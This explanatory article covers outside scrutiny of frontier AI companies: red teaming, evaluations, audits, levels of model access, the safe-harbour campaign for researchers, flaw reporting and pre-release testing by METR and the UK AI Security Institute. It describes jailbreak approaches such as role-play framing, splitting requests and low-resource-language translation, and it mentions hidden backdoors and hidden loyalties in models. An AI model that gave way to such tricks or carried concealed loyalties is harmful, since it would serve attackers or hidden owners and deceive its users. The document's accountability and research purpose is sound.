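# Red teaming and outside scrutiny as a check on AI companies and on concentrated power

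## What outside scrutiny is and what it is meant to check

Outside scrutiny of artificial intelligence is the examination of AI systems, and of the companies that build them, by people who do not answer to those companies. These people include academics who look for faults in public chatbots, government institutes, specialist firms that test models before release, and auditors who read companies' internal records. Most of the attention goes to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes models up to a year behind the best in this category.

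The few companies that train these models decide what the models should refuse to do, when the public gets them and how much the public learns about them. Each developer also knows far more about its model than anyone else does, and stands to gain financially from a good report. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, give two reasons for outside scrutiny. A developer may hide what it knows, as tobacco companies did for about fifty years with data on the harm their products caused. A general-purpose model can also do so many things that even an honest developer will miss some of its faults.

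In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR that Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI developers, were expanding their work with outside evaluators amid doubts about the field's science and independence.

### Four activities and one chatbot

People use the terms red teaming, evaluation, audit and investigation loosely, and often interchangeably. A hypothetical example helps distinguish them. A company runs a general-purpose chatbot. Its published safety policy promises that the chatbot will not explain how to make a poison gas, that staff will test every new version for this, and that the company will not release any version that gives dangerous help on more than 2 percent of the test questions.

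Red teaming means deliberately attacking or probing a system to find its faults before others exploit them or suffer from them. The term comes from military exercises in which a "red" team played the enemy. To test whether a chatbot will give out a dangerous recipe, a red teamer would ask for it outright and, when refused, try other approaches, such as posing as a novelist, spreading the question over twenty harmless-looking messages, or switching languages. If posing as a novelist works on the fortieth attempt, she has proved that a way in exists, but she doesn't know how often ordinary users would stumble on it. Even if all forty attempts had failed, that would not have proved the chatbot safe.

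An evaluation measures a model's behavior with a fixed test. For example, an evaluator might put 1,000 set questions to a chatbot, score the answers by a fixed rule and report that 13 of them gave dangerous help. Anyone can then compare that number with the result for last year's version or a competitor's chatbot. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from public bodies in nine countries and the European Union, defines an evaluation as a set of tasks presented to a model and excludes red-team testing, or "adversarial probing", from its scope. It also warns evaluators to check that a test measures what they think it measures. The 1,000 questions might test schoolbook chemistry rather than how useful the chatbot would be to a poisoner.

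An audit checks a company's claims or practices against a stated standard and ends in a stated conclusion. The auditor may never talk to the chatbot. For example, she might ask for the test records of the last twelve versions, receive ten, establish that the other two tests never took place, and conclude that the company broke its own policy twice, even if the untested versions were safe. A company that promises little will easily pass an audit against its own policies, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to apply laws and good industry practice too. They also propose four levels of assurance to show how far a reader can rely on an audit. In January 2026 they placed the best existing practice at the lowest level. At the highest level, which they consider not yet feasible, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

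An incident investigation starts after something has gone wrong. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses "incident" only for a real event that has led to harm, loss or a breach of policy, and uses "flaw" more broadly for conditions or behaviour that would allow a breach. Suppose a man gets the recipe from the chatbot and hurts someone with it. Investigators would work backwards to find out which version answered him, whether a filter was down, whether anyone at the company knew about the novelist trick, and whether the red teamer's report of it had gone unread.

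Official definitions disagree on where these activities begin and end. NIST's *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, defines the term as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", often in collaboration with developers. CISA's *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency, restricts it to third-party evaluation, which would exclude a company's own red team. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red Teaming*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the definition as fuzzier in AI than elsewhere. Readers therefore learn little from a developer's announcement that it has red-teamed a model unless the developer also says who did the work and on what terms.

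### Who does the testing

In the strict sense, the developer's own staff do first-party testing, outsiders under contract to the developer do second-party testing, and people independent of the developer do third-party testing. Longpre and colleagues call independent, third-party evaluation a cornerstone of AI accountability. The industry uses "third-party" more loosely. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are frontier developers, applies the term to outsiders whom the developer engages. In this looser usage, which is now common, a third-party evaluator is any person or organization outside the developer, and one working for the developer is called "contracted".

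Not all third-party work checks a developer's safety claims. The Frontier Model Forum lists three jobs for third parties: confirming the developer's own tests, trying different methods to see whether its conclusions hold up, and supplementing its staff. The Forum says supplementing is less about evaluating safety claims than about adding expertise or capacity. A biologist who helps a developer write its tests does useful work, but she isn't checking the developer's claims. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, described the problem in a keynote reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*: "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves."

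For now, outside testers with more access to a company's models tend to have less independence from the company. A contracted evaluator may see an unreleased model and confidential documents. An independent researcher chooses her own questions and has no obligations to the company, but she usually has only the public product. Brundage and colleagues describe the contracts behind privileged access as one-off deals whose terms the public rarely sees, and under which developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Their remedies include disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for people moving between auditors and developers, and ways of paying auditors that do not go through the company being audited.

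### How much an outsider can see

Black-box access, the most limited kind, only lets testers send inputs to a model and read its outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes the weaknesses of this approach. Testers can't try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter, and they can miss a backdoor (a secret trigger that changes the model's behaviour) entirely. They also can't tell whether a behaviour comes from the model or from the filters around it. And a developer who knows the test can adjust the model's answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault.

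A tester who can only send prompts and read the replies can learn more if the developer gives her access to versions of the model that the public cannot use. One kind is a checkpoint, a version saved at some point in training, and comparing several checkpoints shows when a behaviour appeared. Another is a "helpful-only" model, which has not had the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. When the public chatbot declines to describe the gas, the tester cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. Testing the helpful-only version removes the second explanation. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes all this as black-box access, because the tester still cannot see the model's internal workings.

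Some kinds of access fall between black-box and white-box. A useful one is access to the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word. Suppose the chatbot gives the recipe one time in a thousand. A tester who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of seeing only refusals (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90), yet a million such requests from the public would produce about a thousand recipes. If the tester can see the probabilities, she can estimate how often rare behaviour occurs without waiting to observe it.

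White-box access lets the tester inspect the model's internal values and computations, including its weights (the numbers set by training) and its gradients (which show how a small change would shift the result). With gradients, the tester can calculate which change to the input pushes the model closer to complying, instead of guessing. The tester can also fine-tune the model, or train it a little further, to see whether a dormant ability surfaces. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which white-box methods exposed capabilities that prompting had missed. The developer can allow all of this without handing over the model. Casper and colleagues describe letting outsiders run whatever analysis they like through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights.

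Auditors can also draw on documents and staff. Brundage and colleagues list possible sources ranging from plain queries to training records, board minutes, user complaints, interviews with executives and casual conversations with employees. Access to documents and staff is separate from access to the model, rather than a higher level of it. An auditor who could inspect every weight of the imaginary chatbot would still need the files, or somebody who remembers, to learn that two versions had skipped their test.

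How much outsiders should get is in dispute. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024)

 treats black-box access as the necessary minimum, on the ground that its results are faithful to how the system behaves in practice, and warns that overly broad access can cost a company its competitive edge or help attackers. The Frontier Model Forum would give assessors "only the minimum information necessary". European officials have leaned the other way. In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, welcomed a draft EU rule that would open up model weights, hosting infrastructure and every level of access that a provider grants its own employees. The case for the minimum is strongest where the question is what the public chatbot does today. It is much weaker for anything that someone has taken care to hide.

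### From access to accountability

Outside scrutiny is supposed to produce accountability in five steps. Outsiders get access, they find something, the public learns of it, the developer responds, and a developer that responds badly faces consequences from a regulator, a court, its customers or its investors.

The imaginary chatbot example shows that outside scrutiny achieves little when a step is missing. If the company closes the red teamer's account, she loses access and can get no further. If she has three days' access but a poor set of questions, she finds nothing, and the company can still advertise that outsiders have tested its product. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, from September 2026, sums up that gap. If she finds the novelist trick but her contract lets the company decide what is published, customers and regulators learn nothing, and neither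 do rival developers whose chatbots may share the weakness. Longpre and colleagues found that recipients of flaw reports do not pass them on to others by default.

Publishing a flaw that the developer hasn't fixed may be worse than saying nothing, because anyone who reads about it could exploit it. Flaw disclosure therefore customarily means telling those who can fix the flaw before telling the public. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* uses public evidence to examine how often developers act on what evaluators find. If a company loses nothing by ignoring a finding, any fix depends on its goodwill.

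Developers can fix a fault without publicizing it. Brundage and colleagues point to tests by British and American government institutes that found safety problems, which developers then addressed before release. Such fixes make a product safer but do less for accountability, because the public has to take the word of the institutes and developers for what was wrong and whether the repair worked.

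Outside scrutiny that fails can also do harm by giving false reassurance. The outside auditors of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, failed to uncover and report its fraud, and their clean audit reassured investors. Anderljung and colleagues blame the auditors' dependence on management, their incentives to avoid criticism, and formulaic standards, among other things. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* likewise warns that a badly built system of AI assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

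### The ASPIRE criteria

In 2023, when outside testing of frontier models was still new, Anderljung and colleagues listed six requirements for it: access, a searching attitude, proportionality to the risks, independence, resources and expertise. Their list, called ASPIRE after the requirements' initials, is still a convenient way to judge such testing.

A "searching attitude" is the least obvious of these. Fixed tests become outdated, and a company can build its product to pass them, as Volkswagen did with cars that met emissions standards only during regulators' tests. Scrutineers therefore have to want to break the system, and they need legal protection when they try in good faith. Proportionality means that scrutiny should grow with a model's capability, its novelty and the number of people it affects. Expertise may be hard to hire, because only a few government bodies may be able to judge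 a biological weapons risk.

In practice, outside scrutiny has been much shorter than the paper proposed. The paper called for at least six months of outside scrutiny or red teaming before deployment, noting that OpenAI's GPT-4 had received six months of evaluation. Under the EU's later code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025.

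The paper examines independence most closely. Drawing on work by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and others, it argues that a developer must give up some control over who the scrutineers are, how they are paid, what they may ask and see, and what happens to their results. Whoever grants access can in effect veto the whole exercise. The paper's acronym has no letter for consequence. The paper concedes in an appendix that scrutiny matters only to the extent that it changes important decisions, and that this may require regulators and the public to have more leverage over developers.

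### Three senses of concentrated power

Most outside scrutiny is meant to check safety. The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social effects such as addiction to AI, but they have no category for a developer's own power. Critics of the industry, however, are often concerned about power. In the keynote that Stanford HAI reported, Chowdhury compared the present to the Gilded Age, the era of the great American industrial fortunes. Concentrated power here means control by a few people or bodies with little to restrain them, and it comes in three forms that call for different checks.

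One form of concentrated power is control over AI technology itself. A few companies decide who may use the strongest models, on what conditions, and whether anyone else may inspect them. A company can hold this power even if its chatbot passes every test that outsiders devise. Evidence of this power is found in the company's computing capacity, contracts and board minutes.

Outside scrutiny is also meant to check control over what a model does and whom it serves. A chatbot that answers honestly about everything except its owner's business, or that quietly favours one candidate in an election, is serving someone other than its user. Such a disposition is a hidden loyalty if somebody has concealed it. Testers can, at least in principle, look for it in the model.

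People can also use AI to gain power over others. A government might have an obedient model read every citizen's messages, or a faction might automate the work of officials whose refusal would once have stopped it. The model may have no fault for a red teamer to find, because it does exactly what its operator asks. Usage records or insiders are more likely to reveal the misuse. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) makes a related criticism of testing that stops at a model's immediate output, and recommends that red teams consider long-term effects on users, work and society.

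The people who scrutinize AI companies can also accumulate power. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditing to direct auditing by governments, partly because it spreads authority more widely and makes politically motivated investigations less likely.

### Five questions for every case

Whether a given piece of scrutiny restrains anyone depends on terms that announcements tend to skip. Five questions bring them out.

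1. Who chose the scrutineers, and who paid them? A developer that does both can drop its critics.
2. What access did they have? This includes which versions they saw, for how long, and which subjects were off limits.
3. What protected them? It may be a contract, or a safe harbour, meaning a promise or rule that good-faith researchers will not face lawsuits, prosecution or bans for their testing. It may be nothing.
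4. Who controlled publication? Many arrangements turn on a redaction right, which allows the developer to remove information from an evaluator's report before it appears.
5. What followed? The answer might be a repair, a delayed release or a fine, and sometimes it is silence.

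## The campaign to protect researchers who test without permission

Many people who probe AI systems have no arrangement with the developer. They work for universities or without pay, and no company edits what they publish. But at the start of 2024, they had little protection if a company objected to their work.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, published on 5 March 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue or ban people who test their released products in good faith. Some of the 23 authors had found well-known faults themselves. Zheng-Xin Yong, for example, had helped show that users could get past GPT-4's safeguards by translating a forbidden request into a language with little text online. An open letter with the same demand came out alongside the paper, with more than 100 initial signatories.

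### Contracts, bans and two American laws

An AI company's usage policy lists what customers may not do with its product, and its terms of service make the list binding. A red teamer testing whether a chatbot will provide a poison recipe has to ask for one, which breaks the contract. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of the published research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Developers often praised outside research in their documents without saying when they would allow it.

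The quickest way for a company to enforce such terms is to close the researcher's account. "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but leaves out most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous. It does describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who showed that Midjourney's image generator had what he and Gary Marcus called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney banned him. He opened two more accounts to finish the work, and the company closed those too and kept the subscription fees. It also added a threat of legal action or a permanent ban for anyone who tries to infringe copyright with its service, although testing for plagiarism involves much the same thing. An academic can lose much more than the fees, because she may need the same account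 for all her other research.

Researchers also risk being sued. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, lets a company sue someone who accesses a computer without authorization or goes beyond the access allowed. A developer could argue that a jailbreaker went beyond the access allowed. The paper acknowledges that the legal analysis is complicated for attacks that consist of typing sentences into a chatbot.

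The other law is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998 to stop people from breaking the digital locks on films, music and software. It prohibits bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. AI systems are copyrighted software, so if a chatbot's safety filter counts as such a measure, tricking the filter might violate the law.

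The paper's evidence on how much research these fears prevented comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues. They reported that people chose milder tests, worked on text when images would have been more revealing, waited for someone else to go first, or showed their results only to friends. The authors admit that this sample leaves out anyone who gave up altogether. Their firmest examples of legal intimidation come from older fields. In one, more than 100 researchers said in 2023 they had stopped studying the social network X for fear that its owner, Elon Musk, would sue them.

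### What seven companies promised

Longpre and colleagues also compared the published policies of seven developers as they stood in early 2024.

| Company | Protection from legal action | Explains how it enforces its rules | Gives reasons when it blocks a user | Appeal against a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research; from January 2024 also some model safety research | Yes | No | Yes |
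| Anthropic | Security research only, at its sole discretion | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Security research only, at its sole discretion | Little | No | No |
| Google | None found | Little | Some | No |
| Inflection | None found | Little | Some | Yes |
| Midjourney | None found | Little | No | Yes |
| Cohere | None, but it allowed attacks on its model if testers reported harmful outputs at once | Little | No | No |

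"Security research" here covers someone who finds a way into other customers' accounts, but not someone who gets the chatbot to write hate speech or explain a poison. OpenAI widened its promise after reading a draft of the paper, though the authors still found it unclear which activities the new wording covered.

Some companies also ran programmes that gave chosen researchers access or free credits. These did little for researchers who weren't chosen. Rejected applicants often heard nothing back, and researchers had a strong impression that knowing somebody at OpenAI helped.

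### The legal safe harbour and the technical one

The paper drafts two promises for companies to adopt. Under one, the legal safe harbour, a company promises not to threaten or sue anyone who does good-faith research under its disclosure rules. It agrees to treat the research as authorized under the CFAA, to bring no claim under the DMCA, and to waive any terms of service that forbid the work. If somebody else sues the researcher, the company will make it known that she acted in good faith.

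In return, the researcher tests only the systems that the policy covers, stays away from other people's data, disrupts nothing, promptly reports what she finds, and keeps the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. This arrangement covers only civil claims, because a company cannot promise that the state will not prosecute. In some places, producing certain images is a crime whatever the reason. The authors therefore ask governments to give guidance and, where appropriate, create their own safe harbours.

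Even with a perfect legal safe harbour, a researcher could still lose her account. Under the technical safe harbour, the company promises to make all reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, to hear appeals, and to restore accounts it closed wrongly. It also agrees not to restrict research merely because the results might hurt its interests.

The paper describes two ways to run the scheme. In the first, a trusted outside body such as a university approves researchers in advance, gives them access through its own API key, and takes responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has already played a similar role for researchers seeking Meta's social media data. In the second, researchers register their topics and timetable beforehand, and company staff check the registration if an account is flagged. Researchers who still lose access can appeal. Ideally,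 an independent reviewer would decide the appeal within about 30 days.

### Who decides what good faith is

Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to judge whether research was done in "good faith", so a company whose faults the research exposed could decide afterwards that it had not been. Longpre and colleagues call removing this discretion the most important condition of a legal safe harbour. Under their proposal, researchers must be able to justify their conduct, in court if necessary, against rules published beforehand.

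Software security hasn't fully settled the matter either. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a standard text from a platform through which companies pay hackers to report faults, excludes research done for extortion. When a company and a hacker disagree about a less obvious case, it refers them to common best practice in the field but leaves open who makes the final decision.

The obvious objection is that misusers would claim the same protection. A man who wants a poison recipe could register as a researcher, or say once caught that he was only testing. The paper's reply is good as far as lawsuits go. The protection depends on what a person did, and someone judges that afterwards. He would have to show that he reported the flaw promptly, kept it quiet and harmed nobody. If he can't, he can be sued just as before, and the criminal law applies to him in any case.

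The reply is weaker for account bans, because a company has to decide whether to cut someone off while the requests are still coming in, when a careful tester and a criminal may be typing the same thing. Registration gives the company some context, but it also brings back a kind of favouritism, since the paper's suggested criteria include whether the account belongs to a recognized academic or research institution. The paper lists no institution for Southen, whose bans are its main example. It acknowledges that companies might choose only friendly partner organizations, and that the trade-off between wider access and misuse needs more evidence.

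### The request for a copyright exemption

Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses from section 1201, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office. In the round that ended in 2024, petitioners asked for an exemption for research into the "trustworthiness" of AI, including biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing outputs. Longpre sat on the panel at the US Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024). The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that supported the request, cited the many signatures on an open letter as a sign that the lack of legal protection was deterring research (*Ex Parte Letter*, 2024). Opponents including the Motion Picture Association warned of piracy and more cyberattacks, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Hacking Exemption Strongly Opposed by Tech, Publishing Groups* (2024).

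The Register recommended refusal, and the Librarian agreed. The reasoning in the US Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) is more favourable to researchers than the result, because the Register concluded that the law probably did not forbid what they were doing. She went through three supposed locks:

- **Accounts.** A password system is a lock, but a banned researcher who opens a new account is using a valid password. That may break the contract. It doesn't break the lock.
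- **Rate limits.** These stop a user from sending too many requests too quickly. Researchers dealt with them by spacing out their requests, which OpenAI's own documentation explains how to do.
- **Safety filters and training.** These do not keep anyone out of the system, since an almost endless variety of prompts gets through. The system processes a jailbreak like any other prompt.

She also found no good evidence that section 1201 had stopped any research. One team had cut back its tests of Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because repeated jailbreak attempts led to suspensions, but nothing suggested that the DMCA had influenced the decision. Southen had opened new accounts and finished his work. The Register also noted that the 2024 safe harbour paper gave no specific example of research that section 1201 had deterred. She thought an exemption might even do harm by implying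 that researchers outside its terms were breaking the law.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which the Register must consult, agreed with most of her reading of the law but wanted the exemption anyway. It thought a jailbreak that extracts the hidden instructions a developer gave a model would violate section 1201, and it gave weight to academics' statements that the law was discouraging them. The two agencies therefore disagreed about jailbreaking, the technique red teamers use most. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that other methods, such as breaking encryption for research unrelated to security, may still be illegal, and that the CFAA remains a risk.

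The Register found that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their own online systems. No exemption could have stopped Midjourney from closing Southen's accounts. The Register's finding weakens the campaign's claims about copyright law but strengthens its case for the technical safe harbour. In the final rule (Federal Register, 2024), the Librarian called section 1201 "ill-suited" to such policy questions and agreed with the Register that AI research deserved Congress's attention.

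### Why software researchers are better protected

Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has told prosecutors to decline cases against good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In 2024, the Librarian of Congress renewed the exemption for security research from section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Many companies also invite hackers to report faults and promise not to sue them.

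These protections are weaker than they look. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, an August 2026 analysis from disclose.io, which campaigns for disclosure policies, notes that the Justice Department's policy gives defendants no right they could enforce in court. The copyright exemption expressly provides no defence under other laws.

These protections also don't transfer easily to AI. A researcher can buy a voting machine and take it apart at home, and the copyright exemption assumes that the researcher either acquired the device lawfully or has the system owner's permission. The strongest AI models run on their developers' servers, so every test uses the developer's computers. The Register wrote that she would have had significant reservations about dropping the permission requirement, partly because unauthorized testing could impose computing costs on the company. In CyberScoop's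 *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, said that the Justice Department's language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

### What companies and governments have adopted since

The campaigners then addressed lawmakers and companies. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argued that Congress had encouraged protection for security research but not for AI safety research. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommended safe harbours and fast-track appeals for researchers. A year after the open letter, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

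In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbour for AI testing. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorized research and to support researchers whom third parties pursue, and they can display a banner on their HackerOne page. Adoption is voluntary, and CyberScoop reported that leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic generally kept tighter control of their own programmes. OpenAI selects the members of its red-teaming network and commissions their work, in some cases for as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's disclosure policy allowed researchers to take only the steps needed to prove that a fault exists, and barred them from revealing it to anyone else without notice from the company. Anthropic said that it supported their right to publish and wanted only to coordinate the timing.

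Government protection has mostly been advisory. A draft guideline NIST published in January 2025 recommends that developers offer a safe harbour to outside safety researchers who act in good faith, but it is not binding. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* examined ten frontier AI measures, four of them already law, in seven states and found no safe harbour in any of the measures. A federal bill introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act, had no provision for security research either.

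The same analysis argues that the state laws could make testing harder. They require large developers to plan for AI-assisted cyberattacks, which gives those companies one more reason to block any request that looks like hacking. The analysis presents this as an inference, since no statute requires developers to block these requests and they were already refusing them. Connecticut's wording is the most helpful because it defines a cyberattack as access without authorization, which excludes permitted testing.

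### One report from discovery to repair

A researcher who is safe from lawsuits and bans still has to get her finding to someone who can act on it. For example, the red teamer whose novelist trick got a recipe out of the imaginary chatbot might find that the trick also works on two rival products.

Our red teamer now has three companies to tell. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 existing systems for reporting AI faults in the 2026 work on FLARE-AI, and found that no two worked alike. The forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Google's reward programme for security faults accepted three of its four categories of prompt attack, and sent complaints about harmful content elsewhere. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. If she tells only one company about the trick, the other two will probably never hear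 about it.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), an earlier paper by Longpre and others, had proposed a remedy borrowed from software security: standard report forms, company programmes that accept reports of every kind of flaw and protect the people who submit them, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. FLARE-AI is an attempt to build the form and part of the shared system.

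It opens with three yes-or-no questions. Has the flaw already caused harm? Could someone with bad intent use it? Does it involve child sexual abuse material? Our red teamer answers no, yes and no. Her second answer brings up questions about how an attacker might use the flaw. A yes to the third would have stopped the ordinary process and directed her to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending such material can be a crime.

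Six of the form's fields are compulsory, and a full report can have about 30. She gives the model and version, and says whether she reached it through the website or through another company's product. Developers told the form's designers they need such details to reproduce a fault, and most existing forms don't ask for them. The form then shows her the company policies the flaw may violate and suggests whom to notify. She can download the report and send it herself, in which case the system keeps no copy. Or she can have the system send it to all three developers at once, along with public databases and CERT, a centre that coordinates repairs to software faults affecting several companies. The report is in a format computers can sort, so recipients can feed it straight into their own repair systems.

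FLARE-AI can deliver her report but can't make the developers fix anything, so what happens next is up to them. Suppose that the first company reproduces the trick within a week, retrains its filter and asks her to try again. She finds that posing as a screenwriter still works, the company fixes that too, and she publishes after 90 days. The second company fixes the fault without replying. The third does nothing, and she has to decide whether publishing would do more to warn its customers or to help people who want to misuse its system.

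Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, between June and August 2025. Security researchers tested early versions of the system by filing real flaws they had already found. They had trouble with ambiguous terms and the lack of an "unknown" option, and the designers fixed both. Several organizations committed to receiving reports through the system. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. They also warn that a collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, which is one reason the system stores nothing by default.

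### Employees who tell outsiders

Outsiders may learn of some failings, such as a skipped safety test, only from employees, who have had reasons to keep quiet. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing OpenAI staff had to agree never to criticize the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would not take anyone's shares and released former staff from the ban on criticism.

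California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers to retaliate against employees who report dangers, if their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. These employees may report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people in the company with the power to act. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that it poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. Such a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

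An engineer who hears that his employer has suppressed a red teamer's report could therefore be protected if he told the attorney general, provided that his job and the danger both qualified. The act does not protect him for telling the red teamer or a newspaper, but it requires the state to run a channel through which any member of the public can report a critical safety incident.

In Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan followed in June 2026 with a broader draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (US House of Representatives, 2026). According to a statement quoted by Roll Call, it would create federal standards for whistleblower protection. It would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The FRONTIER Act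 would also restrict state regulation of developers, but it had no hearing scheduled in late August 2026. Depending on the final wording, either bill could displace parts of SB 53.

### Subpoenas to nonprofit critics

In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for documents or testimony, to several nonprofits that had criticized it. The subpoenas were part of its court battle with Elon Musk, a co-founder who was trying to block its conversion into a more conventional business. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that October that a sheriff's deputy had brought one to his home. The subpoena covered, among other things, his private messages about SB 53, which Encode had campaigned for. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group called the Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked him to name every journalist, congressional office and former employee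 with whom the group had discussed the company's restructuring.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk, that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding such efforts, and that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation. Both groups denied that Musk funded them. Kwon's reply explains the questions about money and Musk better than it explains the demands for messages about a state safety bill or for a list of the people a watchdog had spoken to. Whatever the company intended, a former employee who learns that her name may end up in a court file has a reason to stay silent. The safe harbour that researchers proposed in 2024 would not have helped either group, because it would stop a company from suing people who test its products, and OpenAI was seeking documents from critics for a different lawsuit.

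## Testing before release by METR and the UK AI Security Institute

Developers invite a few outsiders to attack their models, which lets these testers do so without risking a ban. They often get access before the public does, sometimes with the model's safeguards turned off. Two of the best known are METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American nonprofit, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

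Neither METR nor the UK AI Security Institute is funded by developers' fees. METR relies on donations, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations and risk assessments. It does accept free model access and tokens from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and it uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for the tests.

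UK AISI receives £66 million of public money a year and has more than 100 technical staff. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Few people outside the big developers have tested a frontier model, so a government that wants expertise can hardly avoid hiring their former staff. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* justifies a state tester on the grounds that governments can provide publicly accountable evaluations, and that only they can run tests that depend on very sensitive national security knowledge.

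### How an engagement runs

Evaluators sign a nondisclosure agreement before they see an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, as money or free use of its models, though some decline it. OpenAI says that no payment depends on the result.

Both evaluators limit who knows about the work. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved know which unreleased model they are testing and for whom, and they refer to the model by a codename. AISI uses one codename for the company and another for the test.

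UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that staff do as much as they can before the model arrives, including designing and checking the tests and settling the form of the report. They start with automated tests, which take one to two weeks including checks and reporting. If the results are worrying, specialists spend another week or two trying to draw out more of the model's abilities. A big jump in ability can lead to several weeks of expert red teaming, and sometimes to studies of whether people do better at a task with the model than with an internet search.

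A developer in a hurry may leave time for little more than the automated tests. METR tested OpenAI's o3 model in April 2025, as reports described shortened safety testing at the company. According to Digital Watch's summary of those reports, *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race*, OpenAI was relying more on automated tests and less on human reviewers, and it ran some checks on earlier versions of models than the ones it released. OpenAI denied former employees' claims about shortcuts.

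Testing that is rushed or limited to a small computing budget tends to miss abilities, so it makes a model look safer than it is. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that when AISI let models use 100 million tokens in its cyberattack simulations instead of 10 million, their performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher figure.

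The developer reads the evaluator's report before the public does. Under the terms that OpenAI disclosed, evaluators may publish research from their work if it is noncommercial, reveals nothing confidential and has OpenAI's written approval. Anything an evaluator learns by using a version of a model is confidential if the public still does not have that version when she wants to publish. Suppose an evaluator of the imaginary chatbot discovers the novelist trick in an early version, and the company releases only a later one. Under such a contract, her findings from the early version stay confidential unless the company agrees to release them. Under another excerpt, most confidentiality obligations end after two years, but those covering trade secrets do not.

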